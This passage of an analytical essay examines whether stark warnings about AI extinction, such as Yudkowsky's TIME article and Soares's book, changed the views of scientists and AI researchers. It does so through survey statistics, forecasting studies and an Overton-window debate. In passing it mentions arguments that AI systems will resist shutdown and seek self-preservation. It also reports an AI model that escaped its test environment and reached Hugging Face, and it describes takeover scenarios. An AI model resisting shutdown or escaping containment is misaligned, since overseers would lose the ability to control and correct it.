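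Field's figures also show that researchers can think the warnings are exaggerated without dismissing the subject. Before the reading, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. The shares total 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements, which is roughly Marcus's position. A journalist who asked only whether the risk is overstated would have counted these participants as sceptics.

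Field also argues that many AI researchers are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. About 63 per cent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that an intelligent system will tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal. Those who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard more about the subject did not start with significantly higher estimates.

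Field's experiment compared a vivid warning with sober ones, but none of the texts used an extreme framing. Aschenbrenner's scenario is alarming, though he does not claim that extinction is nearly certain, and none of the texts discussed airstrikes.

### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

The idea that AI researchers prefer mild, technical material goes back to a 2022 pilot study, which predates the TIME article. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and Collin Burns gave several introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers, whom they had picked at random from those with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, on seven-point scales.

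The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers. They ranked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt first, followed by an article by Sam Bowman and a talk by Gates, then pieces by Russell and by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They least liked the work of Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, two analysts whom people already worried about AI tend to admire. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and for authors who worked on AI. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation, a focus on existential risk and an emphasis on fear.

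Critics of the extreme framing could cite this result in their favour, but Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind, which is the question that matters here. Steinhardt's posts mainly argue that AI systems change in kind as they grow, and they barely mention alignment or extinction. A reader can enjoy them, agree with them and carry on as before. An article about a different subject might have scored highest on these three scales.

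The result for Gates's own talk weakens the objection. The talk dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, and Gates was not an AI researcher, yet it tied for second place. Participants knew that Gates was running the survey and may have been polite, but they criticised the talk freely in their comments. So AI researchers did not reject everything that mentioned extinction. The talk was partly about a survey of researchers like them, which may have helped.

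Carlsmith's place at the bottom of the ranking also counts against the critics' view, because he is one of the most cautious writers on the subject. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, by multiplying the probabilities of a series of explicit steps. If the researchers disliked his work, they were probably objecting to long philosophical arguments about systems that did not yet exist, since he neither claimed certainty nor made drastic demands.

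Status could also explain much of the ranking. Researchers could test this by showing people the same text under different names, as the psychologists did with the poetry and the sleep essay. Nobody seems to have run such a test on machine-learning researchers using AI warnings.

The pilot is also old. In 2022, a researcher could reasonably call the whole subject speculative. By 2026, examples from real systems could meet the demand for empirical evidence, and a stark text could include them as easily as a mild one.

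### Hours of conversation

Researchers can argue back in an interview, which they can't do with a short text. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers one at a time, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented them with the argument that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. A second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. Both arguments are mild compared with the TIME article, since they include no probability, timetable or demand.

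The interviewees were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. Thirty said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might, apparently later in the conversation. Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again five or six months later, and *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports 82 replies. About half of those followed up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent had done something new at work as a result.

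According to the methods in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, the follow-up question was "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", with yes or no as the only answers. It did not ask which way the beliefs had moved, so the answers do not establish that mild conversation works on AI researchers while stark articles fail. Someone who left the interview convinced that the worriers were confused could truthfully say yes. Most people who said yes probably did become more sympathetic, given that some took new actions at work, but the figure of one half is an upper limit on the size of that group rather than an estimate of it.

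After an hour with a friendly interviewer, people may also be reluctant to say it made no difference. Gates tried to avoid one bias by not mentioning AI safety in the invitation, which asked only in general terms about the benefits and risks of AI. But few people accepted, and Gates thought this had skewed the sample towards friendly people.

Weak evidence suggested that people new to the subject were more likely to report a lasting effect. This would match the pattern at Harvard, where novices were also influenced more than people who already had an opinion. Most physicists and biologists have probably read less about AI risk than the AI researchers Gates interviewed, so they may be easier to influence. They may also be easier to put off, since newcomers have nothing else to compare a bad first impression with.

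Much longer discussions between people with firm opinions have changed their views less. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff of the charity that paid for the project and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

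The question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median answers were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because worried participants lowered their estimates. Many participants did not attribute even this small change to the discussion. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they had done so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

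The project was small, but its timing makes it more relevant. It began within about a month of the TIME article, when people who followed the subject could hardly avoid hearing about airstrikes. The eleven sceptics had every opportunity to harden in response to such warnings, but their median rose slightly instead. However, they were practised forecasters in a project that paid close attention to fair argument, so a biologist who skims a headline may respond differently.

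The sceptics could summarise the other side's case well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. They mostly expected the world to change slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Changing the tone of the warnings could do little to settle a disagreement about how fast the world changes. The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over a thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried experts' was 40.

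Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a set of tests of whether AI systems can survive and copy themselves without human help, but it would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. Another informative sign for both groups was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. If outside scientists are similar, a physicist's colleagues will influence her more, in either direction, than anything Yudkowsky writes. That fits Winer's account of his move from physics to AI safety.

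The Institute's project followed a larger forecasting tournament with a similar outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued about several threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

Scholars in other fields show the same stubbornness. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, after working with their opponents on a joint study, about 34 per cent of scholars said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and the remaining 41 per cent or so said it was complicated. If a scientist's view stays the same after reading the TIME article, the most likely explanation is that scientists seldom change their minds.

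### Messengers and events

Experiments on the general public have larger samples, but they too have mostly varied the subject of a message rather than its strength. Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, did not compare "AI might kill everyone" with "AI will kill everyone", or test whether the speaker matters.

Trippenbach and colleagues came a little closer by varying the tactic within each theme, for instance stating a risk, appealing to a consensus or telling a story. The theme mattered more than the tactic, though on jobs and children people preferred a plain statement of the risk to an emotional story. But like the pilot by Gates and Burns, their survey measured which messages people liked, not what they believed.

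An older series of surveys did measure beliefs before and after. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes ten groups of about 50 people, each shown a different media item. One group watched Elon Musk's "last warning", another watched a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race, and others read articles from Vox and Salon. The share of people who became more aware of the danger ranged from 26 to 64 per cent. That 38-point range is wider than the 22 or so points that chance alone would typically produce in groups this small, so some items probably worked better than others. But the items differed in speaker, length, format and argument, so it is impossible to tell which feature was responsible.

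The most recent test involved a change of messenger but did not isolate its effect. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In the July script, the argument for taking catastrophic risk seriously was that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

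For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that got out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings that people had regarded as fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. But the consultants had also changed the script to admit that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and to say that AI is dehumanising rather than that it makes people stupid. They also did not assign people to the scripts at random. Still, the reaction resembles that of Aaronson, who stopped minding the messianic tone of the warnings once he could read about real incidents on the front page.

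If real incidents matter this much, the argument over wording may be partly out of date. Scientists who dismissed the TIME article in 2023 judged its forecast by its author because they had little other evidence. Those who first hear the same forecast in late 2026 can compare it with what AI systems have done, so they should depend less on the speaker's credentials and manner, though nobody has tested whether they do.

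### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have shown outside scientists AI warnings that differ in confidence, in how drastic the proposed measures are, or in who is speaking. None appears to have varied all three separately for AI researchers or the public either. The studies above also provide almost no evidence about the airstrike proposal, because none of them isolated it.

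Such an experiment would not be very difficult. An experimenter could write eight versions of one article by combining two levels of confidence (a 10 per cent chance of extinction or near-certainty), two proposals (more safety research or a treaty backed by airstrikes) and two authors (a self-taught campaigner or a prominent physicist). Social scientists already use designs like this. In 2025 a survey experiment with 2,142 Americans varied both what people read about AI's effect on the environment and whether the source was a scientist or a journalist.

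The same arithmetic that exposes the weakness of Field's experiment gives the number of people required. To detect a difference of 0.25 points, with s at 0.75 as before, each level of each feature needs about

2 × (2.8 × 0.75 / 0.25)² ≈ 141 people.

Each version combines a level of confidence, a set of measures and an author, so the same 288 people (36 per version) can serve for all three comparisons. Another 144 should read an article on an unrelated subject, since only a comparison with them could reveal a backfire. Only 36 people would read the harshest version, which combines near-certain doom, airstrikes and the campaigner, so the experiment would detect a backfire from it only if the effect were about 0.4 points or more.

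That makes 432 scientists. In Field's survey, about 8 per cent of the people invited got past the reading, so at that rate an experimenter would have to email roughly 5,400. Far more physicists and biologists than that have public email addresses.

The experiment should ask participants for their own estimate of the risk, their opinion of the author, and whether they would go to a talk on AI safety by a colleague in their own department. The last question would test whether talk of airstrikes discredits the moderates. The Harvard poll touched on this, but only among people who had already chosen to hear Soares. The experimenter should repeat all the questions some months later, because participants may forget the argument but remember the airstrikes. Like Gates's, the invitation should ask about AI in general without mentioning AI safety, because otherwise the scientists most tired of the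 subject would delete the email.

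## Did experts' views harden after 2023?

If extreme framings had hardened many experts' dismissal of AI risk, repeated surveys should show their estimates of that risk falling after the TIME article of March 2023. The research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about extinction in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, using mostly identical wording. Their answers to the two most direct questions barely changed, and on a third question they were less alarmed in 2023. There seems to be no such series for scientists outside machine learning, so these results are at best a proxy for what physicists or biologists think.

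### Before and after the TIME article

For the first survey, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to recent authors from two leading machine-learning conferences between June and August, and 738 replied. For the second, it wrote to authors from six venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two surveys' answers to three questions.

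The first question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause that outcome. For the third, respondents had to assume that AI will one day outperform people at every task, and divide 100 per cent among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

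| Question | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Average 2022 | Average 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control over AI causes it | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| The effects of AI are extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

A median of 5 per cent means that half the respondents gave 5 per cent or more. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against misreading this as 5 per cent of researchers expecting a disaster.

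The second row's median should not be higher than the first's, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference in wording probably doubled the median. Comparisons between surveys with different wording are therefore of little use.

Even with the same wording, the 2022 figures are imprecise, because only 149 people answered the first question that year. The standard deviations were 22.1 and 23 points, so the standard error of the change in the average is

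√(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.9 points.

The average rose by half a point, give or take almost 4. Pooling the first two questions gives a fall of 0.2 points, give or take 3. A large fall in concern would have shown up, but a two-point fall could easily have gone unnoticed.

The third question provides the best evidence for critics of extreme framing. The average fell by 5 points, and the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Chance alone would rarely lower that share by more than 5 percentage points. The wider choice of venues doesn't seem to explain the drop either, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published at the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

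But the average probability of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes fell slightly. Researchers who were only reacting against warnings of doom would have had no reason to lower their estimates of extremely good outcomes. The pattern fits Becker's view better, since he rejects both extremes. The fall in the average for bad outcomes also seems to have come largely from there being fewer very worried researchers, since the median did not change. It is not clear that more researchers were dismissive in 2023, as 58 per cent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and about 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, slightly more than in 2022.

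### What a steady median can hide

Suppose 100 researchers all put the risk at 5 per cent. After a stark warning, 40 are annoyed and lower their estimate to 1 per cent, 40 are alarmed and raise theirs to 20 per cent, and 20 don't change theirs. The median is still 5 per cent, although 80 of them have changed their minds.

The average would reveal this, because it rises to

(40 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 40 × 20) / 100 = 9.4 per cent.

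But an average can also miss a split. Suppose 100 people all start at 5 per cent. If 40 of them drop to 1 per cent and 8 rise to 25 per cent, the median and the average both stay at 5 per cent. Those are the two figures newspapers usually print, and neither would show the backfire among 40 per cent of the group.

A split of either kind would widen the spread of answers, but the spread hardly changed in the AI Impacts data. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points on the first question and 29 points on the second in both years, and the standard deviations changed by less than a point. So there is little sign that AI researchers polarised between the two surveys, at least on these questions.

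The AI Impacts surveys could still have missed two kinds of hardening. They did not follow the same individuals, so if one researcher's estimate fell from 10 per cent to 1 while another's rose from 1 to 10, the overall results would look the same. And a researcher who already said 1 per cent in 2022 had almost no room to go lower, so she could have become much surer of her answer, or stopped listening to anyone who disagreed, without changing the number.

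There is some sign of that second kind of dismissal in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which asked some respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55 per cent said to a large extent or almost entirely. Many researchers evidently gave extinction a real chance and still thought that most worried people misunderstood the research. They may have been thinking of Yudkowsky, press coverage or people they knew.

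### ChatGPT arrived in the same months

AI Impacts called the time between the surveys "an eventful fourteen months". Besides the TIME article, those months included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Any change in the answers combines the effects of all these events, so it can't be used to measure the effect of any one of them.

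The new systems clearly had a large influence on researchers' forecasts. Depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question, researchers in 2023 expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than researchers had in 2022. Their estimates of the risk of extinction did not rise, although people who think powerful AI is much closer would probably worry more about it. Irritation at the doom talk may have cancelled out a rise that GPT-4 would otherwise have caused, and the surveys would not reveal such a backfire.

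The steady estimates also have more ordinary explanations. The first two questions set no deadline, so a researcher can move the arrival of human-level AI from 2060 to 2047 without changing her mind about the outcome. Seeing language models at work may also have reassured people, because the models talked like humans and mostly did as they were told. In that case, the warnings may have kept the estimates from falling.

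A survey in February 2023 would have separated the effect of ChatGPT from that of the article, but the effect of GPT-4 would still have been mixed with the article's. Asking respondents in October whether they had read Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes would also have helped, since nearly all of them had heard of ChatGPT but presumably not all had heard of the proposal. Even then, those who had read it might have differed from the others before reading it.

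### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

Some AI researchers reject these surveys as alarmist. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints in early 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many came from a "doomer" perspective, and he disliked having to assume that human-level AI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about the dangers of AI. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

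Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the third question but not to the first, which asks only about "future AI advances". Those two questions have the same median answer. Van Erven's complaint applies to all three questions.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when asked about extinction. Only a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or not at all about the subject, the median estimate was also 5 per cent. Grace saw little incentive to please funders, because funding was easy to find and much of it went on paying respondents $50 each to make the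 sample more representative.

That is a good answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but it doesn't explain what 5 per cent means from someone who can't remember thinking about the question. Field likewise found that many AI researchers don't know the basic concepts of AI safety. Grace seems right to argue that people who mean one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. But people may type 5 when they mean "probably not, but who knows". If so, the figure would tend to stay at 5 per cent whatever TIME publishes, and its stability is weaker evidence against a backfire than it looks.

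Dietterich's refusal raises a different problem, which is that scientists who are sick of doom talk may not answer surveys about it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 used it, and 2 of them said one of their reasons was to prevent what such research leads to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10 per cent of those who don't respond might have similar reasons, though Grace doubts it is that many.

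It is easy to check how much that would matter. In 2023, 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts reached did not respond, so the objectors would be about 8.5 per cent of everyone. Suppose they all put the risk at zero, and the respondents represent the rest. The true median is then the answer at this point in the respondents' own ranking:

(50 − 8.5) / 91.5 ≈ 45 per cent of the way up.

According to Grace, the answer at that point is still 5 per cent. So a boycott of this size would not have changed the headline figure, but it would have left out the very people whose views had hardened most.

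Grace also mentions an accidental test of Yudkowsky's reputation. In 2022 she sent invitations under various names and logos, including those of his institute, MIRI, and none made a systematic difference to the response rate. But she was trying to get more replies, not running a careful experiment, and this was before the TIME article, so it would be interesting to repeat the test now.

### Where the 3 per cent figure comes from

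Sceptics often cite a much lower number, that only 3 per cent of AI researchers worry most about extinction. It comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 categorised answers, 3.4 per cent, or about 126, fell under existential risk. The largest category was malicious use, with 10.6 per cent.

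O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in the media. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the researchers as "saying something else entirely" from those who talk about probabilities of doom. But the two surveys don't conflict. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and thinks a flood of fake news is nearly certain can name fake news as the bigger worry. A question that allows only one answer measures people's top worry, so it can't show that they dismiss the others.

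The figure also depends on how the answers were sorted. Answers about alignment and control (4.0 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) went into separate categories. One respondent in the last category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which is close to what AI Impacts counts as an existential catastrophe. Adding all four categories to existential risk gives 12 per cent, or somewhat less because some answers fell into more than one category. That would be about the same as malicious use, though combining the various kinds of misuse would put misuse well ahead again.

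Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how unsure they are. Grace replied that only 4 per cent of the people O'Donovan's team contacted ended up in its results, while her own survey had a response rate of 15 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. After they removed incomplete responses and those without recorded consent, 4.3 per cent remained. AI Impacts' 15 per cent includes everyone who answered anything, so it is fairer to compare it with the 7.6 per cent.

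O'Donovan's team ran the survey only once, which is its main limitation for judging whether views hardened. Nobody knows what share of respondents would have named extinction in 2022. The answers suggest why some researchers are dismissive. About half of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who did not think it inevitable, 10 per cent named hype as their main worry and 1 per cent named existential risk or alignment. Among those who did, 2 per cent named hype and 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment. Someone who thinks the technology isn't coming may well find warnings about it tiresome, whatever their tone.

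### Newer surveys of AI experts

AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. The newer evidence comes from other groups that asked different questions, and most of it suggests greater concern.

In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 per cent thought slower progress would be best for humanity, while 38 per cent preferred faster progress. Answers depend heavily on wording, so the two surveys do not establish a rise of 15 or 20 points. Still, a majority for slowing or stopping would be surprising if the field had hardened against Yudkowsky's whole cause, since he had called for a stop.

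In answer to a different question, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) says the panel consisted of AI risk experts from industry, universities, government and the community. Because these people study the risk for a living, they are not a good sample for finding out whether others have stopped taking it seriously.

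Employees of the leading AI companies have also become more outspoken. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request is far milder than a ban backed by airstrikes. Signing was voluntary, so the statement doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

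None of this vindicates the extreme framing. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the alarm of September 2026 to both a series of incidents and stark new warnings from AI researchers. The problem of 2023 is therefore worse in 2026, with more events and more warnings in the same few months. The newer surveys do make a lasting and general backfire among AI researchers less likely. Any annoyance the TIME article caused them did not stop many from becoming worried later.

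### Physicists, biologists and other outside scientists

No one appears to have surveyed physicists, biologists or scientists in general about extinction from AI both before and after March 2023. O'Donovan's team came closest, because its sample includes people from other sciences who apply AI in their work. Somewhat over 200 respondents said their job involved AI only slightly (about 5 per cent of the sample) or not at all (32 people), but the published results compare respondents by gender, employer and attitude, not by field. These 200 or so people had also all authored a paper in an AI category, which most biologists never do.

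The forecasting tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who included specialists in biological, nuclear and climate risks as well as AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist at 3 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for experts.

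The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released and before Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes in TIME, so it can't show whether anyone's views hardened afterwards. It does show that a large group of careful people already put the risk well below 1 per cent, and kept their estimates there after hearing the other side's best arguments. A physicist who dismisses the risk today might have done the same.

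These numbers are also unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People gave the lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. A physicist who is used to very small probabilities might give a similarly low estimate without being any more dismissive than a colleague who says 5 per cent.

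The organisers of the tournament could put the same questions again to its biologists, nuclear specialists and climate specialists, whose 2022 answers they still have. A fresh sample of scientists would have no earlier answers to compare. Although there are only a few dozen of these specialists, and all had volunteered to spend months thinking about human extinction, a second round would be the first before-and-after measurement of people outside AI. The organisers could also ask whether they had heard of the call for airstrikes.

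## Did the stark framing widen the Overton window?

A warning that annoys some scientists may make it easier for others to discuss the risk. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say critics overlook this effect. They think somebody had to say bluntly that AI would kill everyone before more cautious people could say it might.

They hope to have changed the Overton window, the range of positions that people consider acceptable to voice in public. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the 1990s at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. People in public life talk about extinction by AI more freely in late 2026 than they did in early 2023. It is much less clear that the extreme framing is responsible, and nearly all the evidence is about politicians and the general public, not outside scientists.

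### Soares's case for speaking plainly

In June 2025, three months before his book appeared, Soares defended the stark framing in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that listeners will treat a belief in extinction as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker presents it as obvious and serious. He suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that the worried Nobel laureates and heads of AI labs do not.

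One of Soares's examples is a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but they toned down their message, and the boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official was already more alarmed than they sounded, and replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that the process could start in as little as three years.

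Soares also thinks that cautious warnings can seem insincere. He says the Californian bill SB 1047 would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who were drafting it to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The bill stayed mild, the legislature weakened it further, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks that people who really expected everyone to die would not have asked for annual reports, and that politicians can tell when something is "fishy". He cites Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who both discussed AI regulation as ordinary economic policy. Cruz said it would set America behind China, and Vance said it would protect the biggest companies from competition. Newport makes a similar complaint about AI companies, arguing that people who believed such warnings would ask for far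 more.

But Soares's main advice is to say what one believes, which is narrower than a defence of extreme framing. In a footnote he explains that by cowardice he means the content of a message, not its tone, and he accepts that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. Soares puts the risk at 95 per cent and wants a worldwide ban, but a researcher who puts it at 10 per cent would be following the same advice if she said so plainly. Evidence that candour works is therefore not necessarily evidence that extreme claims work.

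### How good is his evidence?

Most of it comes from advance praise for the book, in which Soares and Yudkowsky had not softened their views. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also wrote to people they had some remote personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Soares says almost everyone in this group thought the subject was at least important, and most endorsed the book.

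Soares acknowledges that few of the famous strangers he asked replied and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. He tried to keep a table of everyone he had asked but gave up, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. An endorsement is also a weak sign of agreement. Collier notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book although they were much less certain of its main claim. Church is the only outside scientist Soares names, so the endorsements show at most that a stark book does not put off every biologist.

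The evidence from politicians is the hardest to reconcile with a wider Overton window. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would yet endorse it in public. The Overton window is about what people can say in public, so praise given only in private suggests that the position was still outside the window for politicians in June 2025. The dinner likewise shows only that one politician privately believed more than the other guests expected, which is encouraging for a campaigner but is not a change in what politicians can say publicly.

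SB 1047 settles little either. One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, drew the opposite conclusion from the veto, which was that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have passed. Soares concedes that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already thought. He gives more weight to the friend's later reaction to the endorsements, which were "slightly breaking" the friend's idea of where the Overton window was. But the friend still doubts that a bolder bill would have been wise, because bluntness that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. That doubt applies equally to the TIME article. If the window moved between 2023 and 2025 for other reasons, blunt speakers in 2025 benefited from a change they did not cause.

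### Objections from people who share the worry

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried in 2023 that the warnings had succeeded too soon. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty. If so, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and its ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and they would remember 2023 as a false alarm. The greatest danger might begin around then, when leaders who had already risked their reputations would be hardest to persuade again. He wanted campaigners to make clear that nobody knows when the danger will come and that it could be decades away, but he did not say they had been wrong to speak up.

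This is an objection to early warnings in general, including that of Hinton, who had spoken of five to twenty years. It arguably applies less to the TIME article, which gave no date. Ten quiet years would not refute a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, though few newspaper readers would remember that condition. So far, events have gone against Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario, because AI looks more alarming in 2026 than it did in 2023. But the latest warnings are easier to refute than Yudkowsky's in TIME. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, spoke of the end of the decade, and sceptics will quote him if the 2030s arrive without a disaster.

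Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but she rejects the idea that anything which draws attention to the risk must be good, because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and different laws. In her view, the book's "draconian" limits on chips follow from the beliefs that the danger will come from a single AI, that other systems could not monitor or counter it, and that it could improve its own code so much that hardware would hardly matter. Someone who expects several competing AIs to become dangerous gradually, with many chances to catch them misbehaving, would have much less reason to want those limits and would see more point in studying existing systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares think can teach us very little.

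Collier complains that the book gives the sudden jump to superintelligence only two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on such a jump, but Collier disagrees. A scientist who comes across the ban first may assume that being concerned about AI means supporting the ban, and reject both. Or she may reject the ban and then find a smaller request reasonable.

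### From laughter to alarm

Aaronson thought the Overton window was already open before the TIME article appeared. In the post where he explained his 2 per cent figure, he described the fear of AI destroying the world as "now so firmly within the Overton Window" that Henry Kissinger was pondering it in the Wall Street Journal. The post mentions that Purim would be celebrated that night, and in 2023 Purim began on the evening of 6 March, so he wrote it about three weeks before the TIME article and about a week before OpenAI released GPT-4. Neither can have caused what he described, but ChatGPT, which was three months old, might have, and so might Yudkowsky's earlier writing.

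Aaronson begins the same post by suggesting that many of his academic colleagues would laugh at Silicon Valley's "Skynet fantasies" even if a killer robot were reassembling itself in front of them. So in early March 2023, a former secretary of state could discuss the danger in a leading newspaper, while many of Aaronson's fellow scientists apparently still laughed at it.

People in the White House press room also found it funny. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Jean-Pierre several questions about AI on 30 March, the day after the TIME article. He first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. She answered soberly that the administration had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October and had a "comprehensive process" under way. Then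 he quoted an expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

The transcript notes laughter here and several more times before the exchange ended. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* confirms that Doocy was quoting Yudkowsky's article. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre again cited the comprehensive process, said the government was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

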